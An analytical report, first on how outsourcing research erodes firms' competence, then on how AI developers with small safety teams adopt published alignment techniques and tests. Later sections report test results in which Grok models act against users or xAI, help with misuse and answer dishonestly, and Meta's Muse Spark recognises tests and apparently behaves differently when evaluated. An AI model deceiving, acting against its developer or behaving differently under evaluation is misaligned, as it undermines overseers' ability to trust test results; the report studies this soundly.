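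*Outsourcing and industrial decline* (Hamel, Bettis and Bradley, 1992) was an early statement of the concern that firms lose technical competence when they outsource. *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance* (Weigelt, 2009), a study of banks, helps to explain this concern. Outsourcing gives a firm access to a new technology, but the firm may still be unable to fit it into its existing business and profit from it.

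Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, draw on Weigelt to explain how outsourcing research can weaken a firm's ability to use the results. Firms learn to combine outside results with their own partly by doing research. If the supplier does the research, much of the unwritten knowledge stays with the supplier's staff, and without it the buyer may misread even the written results.

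Grimpe and Kaiser also give two reasons why heavy outsourcing could hurt a firm that has kept its technical competence. Rivals can hire the same contractor, so the results may not set the firm apart, and supervising contractors takes up managers' limited attention. A finding that heavy outsourcing hurts performance therefore does not by itself show that outsourcing hollowed out firms' competence.

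### What does the buyer need to know?

The main reply to the argument is that a firm can stop making a component, buy it instead, and still understand it. Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt argued in 2001, using the example of aircraft engines, that firms can "know more than they make".

Fine and Whitney (1996), in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?*, offer a way to tell when this is true. A firm is dependent for capacity if it could do the work itself but lacks the time, money or space, and dependent for knowledge if it couldn't do the work at all. They credit the distinction to Geoffrey Parker.

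In the mid-1990s, Toyota depended on suppliers for manufacturing capacity in some components and for technical knowledge in others. It designed and made virtually all its engines. It designed all its transmissions, but suppliers made 70% of them. For electronics, it relied on suppliers for design and development as well as manufacture.

The two kinds of dependence can look the same from outside. One American carmaker made half shafts, which connect the transmission to the wheels, for itself and for American and Japanese competitors. The American customer specified basic requirements such as torque. The Japanese customer also specified detailed tests, and when a design failed one, its engineers guided the supplier to a solution they already knew, because their company made similar shafts. Both customers bought the same kind of part, but only the American one depended on the supplier for knowledge.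 The case also shows why lost competence is hard to separate from poor supplier management, since the Japanese customer managed its supplier well partly because it knew how to make the part.

Fine and Whitney combine this distinction with a second one, between items that engineers can design separately from the rest of a product and items that they must design together with it.

| | Buyer lacks the knowledge | Buyer lacks only capacity |
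|---|---|---|
| **Item separates cleanly** | Possible trap, because suppliers could replace the buyer | Best case for outsourcing |
| **Item is closely tied to the rest** | Worst case, because the buyer doesn't understand the item or how to fit it in | Acceptable, because the buyer can still fit it in |

Hewlett-Packard tried to avoid the trap in the top left with its Kittyhawk disk drive of the early 1990s. The company had decided that it couldn't afford to keep up with every part of disk-drive technology, so it set the drive's size, storage capacity and power consumption, then contracted out the design of the motor, disks, heads and chips. Citizen Watch assembled the drive. Hewlett-Packard kept the operating software and the read-write control system in-house.

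Fine and Whitney asked why Citizen couldn't gather the same suppliers and sell drives itself. Insiders usually answered that Hewlett-Packard could foresee what customers would want in two years and turn it into engineering specifications. On this view, Hewlett-Packard had given up knowledge of the components but kept knowledge of the whole system. The insiders had an interest in believing this, and Fine and Whitney leave open who had the knowledge to design the drive.

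Fine and Whitney argue that every buyer needs some basic skills, which are finding qualified bidders, writing a competent specification, evaluating bids and checking that the delivered item meets the specification. More demanding skills include improving a bid and helping a supplier that runs into technical trouble. The most demanding is being able to make the item in-house. The hollowing-out argument depends on how much hands-on work a firm must do to keep the basic skills, which Fine and Whitney don't settle. They also call their views somewhat speculative.

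Even the basic skills for outsourcing research are demanding. A carmaker can test a half shaft on a rig to see whether it breaks, but a firm that commissions a study of why a material fails doesn't know the right answer beforehand. It has to judge the contractor's methods, which takes someone who understands them.

Kamuriwo and Baden-Fuller describe a counterexample to the worst case in the table in *Knowledge integration using product R&D outsourcing in biotechnology*. They followed two firms over time, one that did its core R&D itself and one that continually outsourced it. The outsourcing firm's work did not divide cleanly into separate parts, but the firm avoided the expected loss of control, partly by treating the work as if it did. One firm's success doesn't show how often others could do the same.

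### Losing to a supplier without losing competence

American consumer electronics is a standard example of how outsourcing can turn suppliers into competitors. In Fine and Whitney's account, the outsourcing began after the Second World War, when American companies had Japanese firms put components onto circuit boards. The Japanese firms used what they learned from assembly to develop components, and then whole products. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, they took over transistor radios, then black-and-white televisions, then colour ones, until they had completely replaced their original customers.

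The order of events fits the hollowing-out argument, but the work that moved first was assembly, not research. The suppliers' new skills may also have mattered more than the American companies' loss of skills, since a supplier that learns to design televisions is a threat even to a customer that still designs good ones. Fine and Whitney's short history doesn't cover what the American engineers could still do when their companies lost each market, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

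Until the late 1970s, IBM made all the main parts of its computers and had broad expertise in them. To compete quickly with the Apple II, it bought the microprocessor for its personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other companies could buy the same parts and build compatible machines, and much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft.

IBM had the expertise to work on both parts, so it seems to have depended on its suppliers mainly for speed. The parts also separated cleanly from the rest of the machine. This should have been the best case for outsourcing according to Fine and Whitney's table, yet they cite it as an example of the risk that suppliers will capture the profits. The table leaves out bargaining power. A firm that keeps its researchers can still lose out if it lets a supplier control the part that every competitor needs, so better contract terms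 might have helped IBM more than a larger laboratory.

### Direct evidence of lost skill

Reitzig and Wagner (2010) come closer to measuring a loss of competence, because they looked at how well firms did a related task they had kept in-house. Firms that outsourced more of their patent filing did worse in patent litigation. People who prepare an application may learn where the patent is weak, which would help them if the firm later has to defend it in court.

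Reitzig and Wagner also show that the benefit of learning by doing the work differs from the cost of forgetting after handing it over. We therefore can't estimate what a firm will lose by closing a department from what another firm gained by opening one. This limits what we can infer from the evidence on complementarity, most of which compares firms that do research with firms that don't.

Firms could offset part of the loss of skill by using both internal and external suppliers for the same kind of work. This suggests that a firm can keep a skill without doing all the work itself. But the result comes from patent filing, which is legal and technical work that follows a set procedure, so it may not carry over to research.

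### The point at which contract research stops helping

Grimpe and Kaiser looked for this point in three rounds of the German innovation survey, from 2001, 2005 and 2009. They had 4,564 observations on 3,966 firms that had introduced new products. About a third of the observations were of firms that contracted out some research, spending 2.1% of sales on it on average. They measured performance by the share of sales from products new to the market, and estimated the contribution of contract research as

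0.985E − 0.567E² + 0.145EI

E is spending on contract research and I is spending on in-house research, both divided by sales. For a firm with no in-house research, the curve peaks at E = 0.985/(2 × 0.567) ≈ 0.87, so more contract research stops helping only once it costs about 87% of sales.

Grimpe and Kaiser say that firms rarely reach the peak, and very few can be close to it. Among those that outsourced, 90% spent no more than 4% of sales on contract research and 99% spent no more than 38%, which leaves about 15 observations above 38%. A company that spends most of its revenue on contract research is more likely to be a young one with little to sell than an old one that has lost its researchers. As spending rises from zero to 4% of sales, the return to contract research falls by only about 5%.

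The last term in the formula is positive, so in-house and contract research are complements, as *Gains and Pains from Contract Research*, an earlier paper by Grimpe and Kaiser, had found. The effect is statistically clear but small. Firms that outsourced spent an average of 8.3% of sales on in-house research, which raises the return to contract research by only about 1%. For the 1% of firms that spent the most on in-house research, it raises the return by about 10% and moves the peak from 87% of sales to 96%.

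Joint research mattered far more. In a separate version of the model, having three kinds of research partner instead of none raised the return to contract research by nearly half. Joint projects keep a firm's own staff involved, so they may preserve the competence a buyer needs. But firms that are good at finding partners may also be good at choosing contractors.

A larger problem is that the study measures outsourcing as a share of sales. A firm that spends 1% of its sales on research and outsources all of it has no laboratory left. A firm that spends 10% and outsources a tenth of it still does most of its research in-house. Both spend 1% of sales on contract research, so they appear at the same point on the curve, as light users. The model does include in-house spending, and it implies that contract research helps even firms that do no research of their own. This conflicts with the Dutch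 panel study, in which contract research slightly lowered productivity at such firms.

### Does a research unit make outsourcing pay better?

Bianchi, Croce and colleagues (2016), in *Organizing for Inbound Open Innovation*, followed 841 Spanish manufacturers between 1999 and 2007. The firms each introduced an average of 4.25 new products a year. The number peaked when firms spent 2.06% of sales on outsourced research, a far lower share than at the peak in Germany.

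Part of the difference probably comes from how the studies treated extreme values. The Spanish study capped outsourced research at 3.4% of sales, while the German data included firms that spent more than ten times as much. A few extreme cases can largely determine where a fitted quadratic turns down, as they also can for the number of outside sources a firm uses. The two studies also measured performance differently. Managers can't safely rely on either peak. The average Spanish firm that outsourced research spent only 0.45% of its sales on it.

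Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether having a dedicated R&D unit changes the return on outsourced research. The figures below come from their coefficients, with the number of new products set at 100 for a firm that has neither a unit nor outsourced research.

| | No outsourced research | Outsourced research at 1% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| **No R&D unit** | 100 | 194 |
| **R&D unit** | 221 | 285 |

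Outsourcing adds 94 for a firm without a unit and 64 for a firm with one, so outsourcing and having a unit are substitutes by the four-payoff test. When a firm spends 0.12% of sales on outsourcing, the median among firms that outsourced, it gains about 10 without a unit and 9 with one, so there is almost no interaction. The interaction is also significant only at the 10% level, which is fairly weak evidence.

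Having a unit seems to slightly lower the level of outsourcing at which returns peak, if it changes it at all. The same coefficients put the peak at 2.16% of sales for firms with a unit and 2.29% for firms without one. Bianchi and colleagues see a different advantage in having a unit, which is that the firm can outsource more before returns turn negative, but they compare the 2.16% with the 2.06% peak in the model for all firms rather than with the peak for firms that have no unit.

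The "unit" may not have been a laboratory, either. The survey question was whether a firm had a department or committee for technology or R&D, so a firm could answer yes if a few managers met to discuss research. The result is better evidence of how firms organise research than of whether they need researchers.

The study contains weak evidence that firms can get some of the judgement they lack from outside experts. Outsourcing research worth 1% of sales raised the number of new products by 62% in firms that consulted outside experts on technology, and by 26% in firms that did not. This difference, too, is significant only at the 10% level. If it is real, a firm that has lost its specialists could pay an independent expert to check a contractor's work, though it would still have to choose the expert.

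### Does outsourcing cause decline, or do declining firms outsource?

A firm whose research is failing has good reason to look for outside help, as Higgins and Rodriguez found among drug companies. Comparing such firms with their rivals could easily make outsourcing look like the cause of a decline that had already begun.

In Germany, though, firms with contract research made 10.6% of their sales from products new to the market, compared with 7.5% for other firms. They also spent more of their sales on in-house research (8.3% against 5.8%) and were about twice the size. These firms were adding contract research to their own research, not replacing it. But their success may have paid for the outsourcing rather than resulted from it.

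Neither study can establish the direction of causation. Grimpe and Kaiser observed each firm 1.2 times on average, so they could seldom see what happened after a firm began to outsource more. Bianchi and colleagues had longer records and averaged outsourcing over three years, so some of the spending they measured came before the new products. But a firm in a long decline would show the same pattern of rising outsourcing followed by fewer products, even if outsourcing did no harm.

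A better test would use an instrument for outsourcing, such as a regional subsidy for contract research. Researchers would need to follow firms for years and record who left, what the remaining staff could still do and how well the firms chose their contractors. Sales of new products alone would miss the early stages of lost competence, because firms can keep selling what their former researchers developed.

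### Can a firm rebuild what it has lost?

A firm that closes its laboratory could lose its knowledge slowly and rebuild it slowly, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a firm with a steady research budget closes its laboratory for five years, then reopens it with the same budget. Suppose also that its knowledge loses 15% of its value each year, the rate that Ceccagnoli and colleagues assumed for drug companies.

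| Time | Knowledge, as a share of the original level |
|---|---|
| Laboratory closes | 100% |
| One year later | 85% |
| Five years later, when the laboratory reopens | 44% |
| Five years after reopening | 75% |
| Eleven years after reopening | 91% |

In the first year the firm saves its whole research budget and loses only 15% of its knowledge, so closing the laboratory looks like a success. Getting back to 90% takes about twice as long as the closure lasted. Real losses may be more abrupt, because a team can leave all at once. Recovery may be slower than in the table if Cohen and Levinthal's lockout argument is right, or faster if the firm hires an experienced team.

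Documented cases of firms rebuilding competence are harder to find than warnings about it. Fine and Whitney report that by 1994 Toyota seemed to be building its own expertise in electronics, as electronics became more important to its cars. This suggests a firm can move into work it has long left to suppliers. But Toyota had money and strong engineering in related fields, and it was acting before its dependence on suppliers had done obvious harm.

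Technical competence can take a long time to build. Fine and Whitney cite research by Takahiro Fujimoto that documents several cases in which Toyota spent 20 years developing a supplier of a single item before it could usually leave the detailed design to that supplier. These suppliers were building competence for the first time, so a firm that still had some of its old engineers might rebuild its competence faster.

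Firms are unlikely to innovate more just by buying patents. *How to Benefit from Balancing External Knowledge Acquisition?*, a study of 77 listed Chinese electronics firms from 2004 to 2016, found that purchased patents had no significant effect on innovation and acted as a substitute for in-house research. Patents that a firm's own inventions built on, as measured by citations, complemented its research. Purchased patents may have helped less because they came without the inventors' tacit knowledge.

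The supplier may lose the knowledge too. Fine and Whitney note that makers of factory equipment go through severe booms and slumps, and that customers rarely control how many experts these suppliers dismiss in a slump. A firm that has given up its own expertise could then have nobody to turn to who understands the equipment it uses.

Fine and Whitney conclude that a firm should keep its technical capabilities when in doubt. But they acknowledge that an internal team with no competitors can become complacent and that a breakthrough elsewhere can make its skills obsolete. Doing a small part of the work in-house may be cheaper insurance than keeping a full laboratory. The patent study supports this to some extent, since firms that used both internal and external suppliers lost less, but it doesn't show how small the internal part can be.

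## How does the use of published alignment research differ between AI developers with large and small safety teams?

AI developers publish many of their results, including alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, or for checking that it does. A developer with few safety researchers can copy these methods for free if its staff can make them work, whereas drug companies usually have to pay for another company's results.

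Some AI developers with small safety teams clearly use published alignment research. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no papers in a recent count of published safety research, yet it has built on methods from both OpenAI and Anthropic, in one case within about three months. Developers that do little safety research of their own most visibly adopt ready-made tests and training methods that also improve the product. Much less is public about whether they use techniques that could make a model less useful.

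### How much safety research does each developer do?

Few developers disclose the size of their safety teams, so the usual substitute is a count of their papers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, counts technical safety papers from nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
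|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers. The four developers that published none are xAI in the US, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France.

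Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list, up to July 2025, for the AI Lab Watch project. The Institute extended it through May 2026 and added xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, such as tests for dangerous abilities and research on what happens inside a model (interpretability). It leaves out research on making models more capable, papers on false statements by models, and model cards (the reports developers publish about new models).

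Leaving out model cards makes some companies look less active than they are. Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has more than 150 pages, mostly about safety testing, but isn't included in Meta's count of nine. Companies also leave some safety research unpublished. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and said that unpublished work could be a significant gap in their count.

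A count also gives a short paper the same weight as a project that took a large team a year. Finke faced this problem in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* when estimating what share of the three companies' output concerned safety. The sample combined 86 posts from Anthropic's website and 59 from OpenAI's with 233 DeepMind papers, although posts and papers are very different kinds of publication. Safety's share seemed to be falling at Anthropic, while the Institute's count of Anthropic papers nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Both could be true if Anthropic's other publications grew faster, but a reader pointed out that Finke had missed posts Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site.

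Publishing research is different from using it. A company can publish a technique it never uses in its products, or use other people's techniques for years without publishing anything.

The Institute also asked developers how many technical staff their safety teams had. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. Z.ai has no papers in the count, so a company without papers can still have safety staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. xAI didn't return the survey, and the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, though some staff there must do the safety training and testing that the company reports. The paper count can separate three developers with a lot of published research from six with little, but it can't rank those six.

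### Who supports outside researchers?

The three developers with the most papers also do the most to train and fund outside researchers. All three supply mentors to MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers. Anthropic also runs a four-month fellowship that provides funding and mentoring. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer outside researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to about $1,000. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund worth $5 million to $15 million a year, but that figure is less certain because it comes from a third-party grants website.

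The Institute found no formal mentoring or grant programme at the other six. Few developers are as open about relying on outside work as Amazon, which the Index doesn't cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Amazon's safety framework describes funding university research on alignment, publishing some of its own, and "borrowing learnings" that academics present at conferences.

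DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral publish little safety research, but they make it easier for others to do some. They release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can study or modify them. DeepSeek also releases versions from partway through training. Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish more safety research, reserve deep access to their models for a small number of selected testers.

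The Institute identified no deep access for outsiders at xAI. However, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the company gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to check for deception and scheming. The Institute's definition of deep access includes early access to unreleased models, so "none identified" in the Index is better read as "unknown" than as "none".

### Preference training

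Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's opinions of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which one they would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of the method in 2017.

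Delaney and colleagues note that RLHF began as a safety technique but also makes a model more helpful to its users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common and well established, and mentions open-source projects that release data, code and training recipes for it. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI lists RLHF among the methods it uses to train the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm.

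In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that doesn't use a reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on the same pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. DPO needs less computing power and is easier to run.

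DPO spread quickly among developers with few or no papers in the Index. Mistral used it for the chat version of its Mixtral model in December 2023, a little over six months after the Stanford paper, and DeepSeek reported using it in January 2024. Alibaba and Meta also used it in 2024, for Qwen2 and Llama 3. In the original version of DPO, preferred answers can become less likely along with rejected ones, so Meta added a term to prevent this. xAI mentions reinforcement learning but not DPO in its Grok 4.20 card, so it is unclear whether xAI uses DPO.

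Having a safety team probably made little difference to whether a developer adopted direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers use preference training to improve a model's tone and accuracy as well as to teach it to refuse, so anyone building a chatbot has a commercial reason to use DPO, and the engineers who train the chatbot can implement it. DeepSeek and Mistral had plenty of these engineers, whether or not they had safety researchers.

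### Training on written principles

A developer can write down how the model should behave instead of relying only on people's ratings. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and the developer trains on those judgments. In December 2024 OpenAI published a related method, deliberative alignment, which uses examples to train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

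xAI reports training Grok 4.20 on examples in which the model reasons about xAI's refusal policy, a method it calls "similar in spirit" to OpenAI's. It then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests, so that the model would refuse the harmful ones without refusing too much else. For certain subjects xAI also used techniques similar to those in an OpenAI paper of August 2025 on "safe completions", which trains a model to give the most helpful safe answer it can instead of simply refusing.

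The Grok 4.20 card appeared in April 2026, about 16 months after the paper on deliberative alignment and eight months after the one on safe completions. xAI may have started using either method earlier without reporting it, so these are the longest the delays could have been. The company doesn't explain how its versions differ from OpenAI's, so "similar in spirit" could describe a careful adaptation or a partial copy.

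Grok 4.20's compliance with harmful requests depended heavily on the kind of request. It complied with almost none of the harmful requests in ordinary chat in xAI's own test, but with 30% of those in AgentHarm, a public benchmark that asks a model to use software tools for malicious tasks such as fraud. Meta tested several models on AgentHarm the same month.

| Model | Developer's safety papers | Harmful tasks it complied with |
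|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22% |
| Muse Spark | 9 | 26% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI's own test) | 0 | 30% |

These results don't establish that developers get more from safety training if they do more research on it. xAI may have run the test differently from Meta, and Google's Gemini scored much closer to Muse Spark than to Claude despite Google DeepMind's 40 papers. A gap between developers in one month's results also may not last. Meta's next version, Muse Spark 1.1, complied with only 3% of requests in July, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), although part of that drop could come from Meta's switch to a checked subset of AgentHarm.

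### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things by removing material such as detailed information on biological weapons from its training data. Several research groups have developed ways to do this. Bengio and colleagues consider it promising, especially for preventing complex abilities such as helping to develop a weapon. It works less well against simple abilities such as writing offensive text, and the datasets are so large that some dangerous material will probably get through.

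Filtering should be particularly valuable to DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral because they release their models' weights. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", a method for removing knowledge from a trained model. Knowledge the model never had is harder to add. However, filtering can also remove knowledge that customers would pay for. The skills used to attack a computer system, for instance, overlap with those of a good programmer.

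Meta says its protections for Muse Spark start with "filtering the data the model learns from", but doesn't specify what it removed. xAI doesn't mention removing dangerous material in its account of how it trained Grok 4.20. For Grok 4.6, xAI used automatic checks to screen out "problematic traces" from examples that earlier models had written, but "problematic" could mean dangerous or merely wrong. Neither account shows whether xAI filters its data for safety.

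Test scores also don't establish whether a developer filtered its training data. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so a model that had never seen such material should do badly. Muse Spark scored 88% even though Meta says it filters, so Grok 4.20's score of 91% doesn't establish that xAI doesn't. Meta may have filtered for something else, or its filter may have left enough ordinary biology for the model to work out the answers. A developer's report that it filters is therefore weak evidence that filtering had much effect.

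### Ready-made safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks users' requests, or the main model's answers, and flags harmful ones so the developer can block them. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a safety classifier that other companies could download. Such classifiers are about the easiest kind of outside safety research to use, because a developer can put one in front of its model without retraining anything.

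Companies commonly use classifiers and similar filters, whether or not they publish much safety research. Anthropic has developed what it calls constitutional classifiers. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team's work included safety classifiers. xAI's input filter for Grok 4.20 blocked almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. With Grok 4.6, xAI added filters for other subjects, including self-harm and child sexual abuse material, but only in some of the products and services that run the model.

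The origins of the classifiers are much harder to trace. Neither xAI nor Z.ai specifies whether it started from a ready-made classifier, adapted one or built its own. Meta describes its safeguards for Muse Spark only in outline, because publishing the details could help people get around them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from telling how much these companies rely on each other's work.

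### Automated alignment tests

The clearest case of fast uptake is Petri, a tool from Anthropic that uses one language model to test another. The testing model puts the other in invented situations, such as discovering that its employer is doing something terrible, and a grader judges the tested model's behavior. Anthropic published version 2.0 in 2026, and on April 7 xAI reported using an internal tool built from it, so uptake took at most a little over three months. xAI adapted the tool by writing starting scenarios by hand and making the situations more realistic.

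The tool gave xAI useful information, including some bad news. The table shows how often each model behaved badly in the relevant scenarios.

| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helps with misuse when its standing instructions encourage it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Confirms a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Acts against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
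| Acts against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |

Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4 on four of the five measures, but it was twice as likely to help with misuse when its standing instructions encouraged it. xAI attributes this to the model's improved ability to follow such instructions. The company still released the model. The behaviour section of its Grok 4.6 model card, published four months later, includes no alignment audit, so it is unclear whether xAI still runs one.

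The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published MASK, a test of honesty, in March 2025. It compares a model's answers to the same question with and without pressure to lie. By late August, xAI had run the test and set a limit of 50% dishonest answers in its safety framework. A week after publishing the framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, despite a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts that xAI justified the release partly by arguing that few people would use the model as a general assistant.

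xAI kept using MASK, but changed how it graded the answers. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company describes following the original procedure and training the model to be more honest. By April 2026 it was using a modified version, on which Grok 4.20 gave dishonest answers 27% of the time. By August it was using "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and Grok 4.6 scored 1.9%. The change makes sense, since an actor reading a script isn't lying. But it also means that the fall from 27% to 1.9% doesn't show how much more honest the model became. A developer with the skill to improve an outside test also has the skill to make it easier, and it takes another expert to tell the difference.

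Meta uses a wider range of outside tests. Its scorecards for Muse Spark include MASK, AgentHarm, Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test and a Google DeepMind test of whether a model can act stealthily. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta also used PropensityBench, which researchers at the university developed with Scale AI. Meta improved some of the tests it borrowed, including StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards.

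A developer that relies on published tests runs the risk that its model may recognise them. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model it had examined. Meta then found evidence that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly outside ones whose materials were public. This makes later improvements harder to interpret. Between April and July, misbehaviour on the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7% for Muse Spark to 1.1% for Muse Spark 1.1, but the newer model may behave better or may have become better at recognising the test. A developer that writes its own tests and keeps them private has less of this problem.

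Developers with large research programmes also use outside testers. OpenAI includes alignment evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research in its report on GPT-5.6. But they also have their own tests to offer. Anthropic uses its own automated audit to compare Claude Opus 5 with earlier models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an exchange that year in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models. xAI and Meta could learn from anything the two companies published afterwards, but a company needs good tests of its own to take part in such an exchange.

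There is less to report about interpretability tools, although interpretability accounted for 24% of the papers in the 2024 study by Delaney and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic both named interpretability teams in the Institute's survey. xAI doesn't mention using such tools in its Grok 4.20 card, so it is unknown whether it uses them.

### Do only the techniques that improve products spread?

This table covers reported use by the six developers with nine papers or fewer.

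| Technique | Where it came from | Who reports using it | Longest possible delay | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stanford, 2023 | Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta | About 6 months for Mistral | Yes, by Meta |
| Reasoning about written safety rules | OpenAI, 2024 | xAI | 16 months | Probably, but xAI gives no details |
| Safe completions | OpenAI, 2025 | xAI | 8 months | Probably, but xAI gives no details |
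| Filtering training data | Several groups | Meta | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ready-made classifiers | Meta and others | Unknown, though xAI and Z.ai use or develop classifiers or filters | Unknown | Unknown |
| Petri 2.0 | Anthropic, 2026 | xAI | About 3 months | Yes |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, 2025 | xAI, Meta | Under 6 months for xAI | Yes, by xAI |

DPO fits the idea that techniques spread if they make products better. It spread quickly and reached the most developers, including two with no safety papers. Safe completions fits too, because customers dislike a model that refuses harmless requests.

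Running Petri on a chatbot doesn't make it better for users, yet xAI adopted Petri faster than any of the training methods in the table. Delaney and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Besides making products more useful, safety research can improve a company's reputation and help it comply with regulations, and publishing test results can do both. Testing also leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can still release it after a bad result, as xAI did with Grok Code Fast 1.

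A better guess is that developers with little safety research readily adopt techniques that help the product or at least don't harm it, and are slower to adopt those that might make it worse. The best example of a technique that might make the product worse is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Of these six developers, only Meta, which has the most safety papers, clearly reports doing it. But this is one technique, and low reported use could reflect secrecy as easily as reluctance, because companies tend to say little about their training data for commercial reasons.

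Most of the detailed evidence also comes from xAI and Meta, which are both unusual. xAI has published no counted safety papers but describes its borrowing fairly openly, while Meta has a named alignment team and far more money than most developers. The Index also covers DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, but it mostly grades their policies and published research and doesn't track which outside techniques they use in training.

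Grok 4 shows how easily missing documents can be mistaken for missing safety work. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes the model's release in July 2025 without a system card. xAI claimed to have tested the model internally, but outsiders could not see what it had used. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025), published on August 20, reports results on AgentHarm, a benchmark that outside researchers had published ten months earlier.

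## Would an AI developer that relies on outside safety research need a strong safety team of its own?

A developer would probably need a strong safety team for some work, such as deciding whether a new kind of model is safe to release, but probably not for adding a published safety classifier. AI agents can already do a lot of the work in between. Nobody has measured whether outside research improves safety more at developers with strong teams than at those without, so both sides of the argument rely on evidence from other industries and on early evidence about agents and outside evaluators.

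### The case for a strong team

A developer with no safety team that wants to make its model less deceptive can choose among many published methods, but someone has to judge which ones will work on a model as large as its own. Researchers often develop these methods on small open models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mostly used models of two to seven billion parameters, and confirmed its methods on models up to 4.7 times as large. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about five trillion parameters, roughly 700 times as many as a seven-billion-parameter model.

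Some published results may not hold up even on the models their authors used. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an event where 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from a leading machine-learning conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers, and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Some of the failures probably reflect missing data or small-scale tests, but a developer choosing a method would need to know which failures those were.

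A sound method can still be hard to use. Falck and colleagues point out that a paper leaves out much of the research behind it, so anyone repeating the work has to experiment to fill the gaps. A developer also has to fit the method into its own training process, where fixing one fault can make another worse. For example, consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a request change, but Chen and colleagues cite evidence that it can entrench bad tendencies the model already has.

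Developers also have to interpret what outside auditors tell them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors give their full reports to a company's board and executives, and publish only a summary or a redacted version. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so someone at the company has to notice when a change matters. The evidence may also be ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. An executive with no experts to consult would have had little basis for choosing between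 the interpretations.

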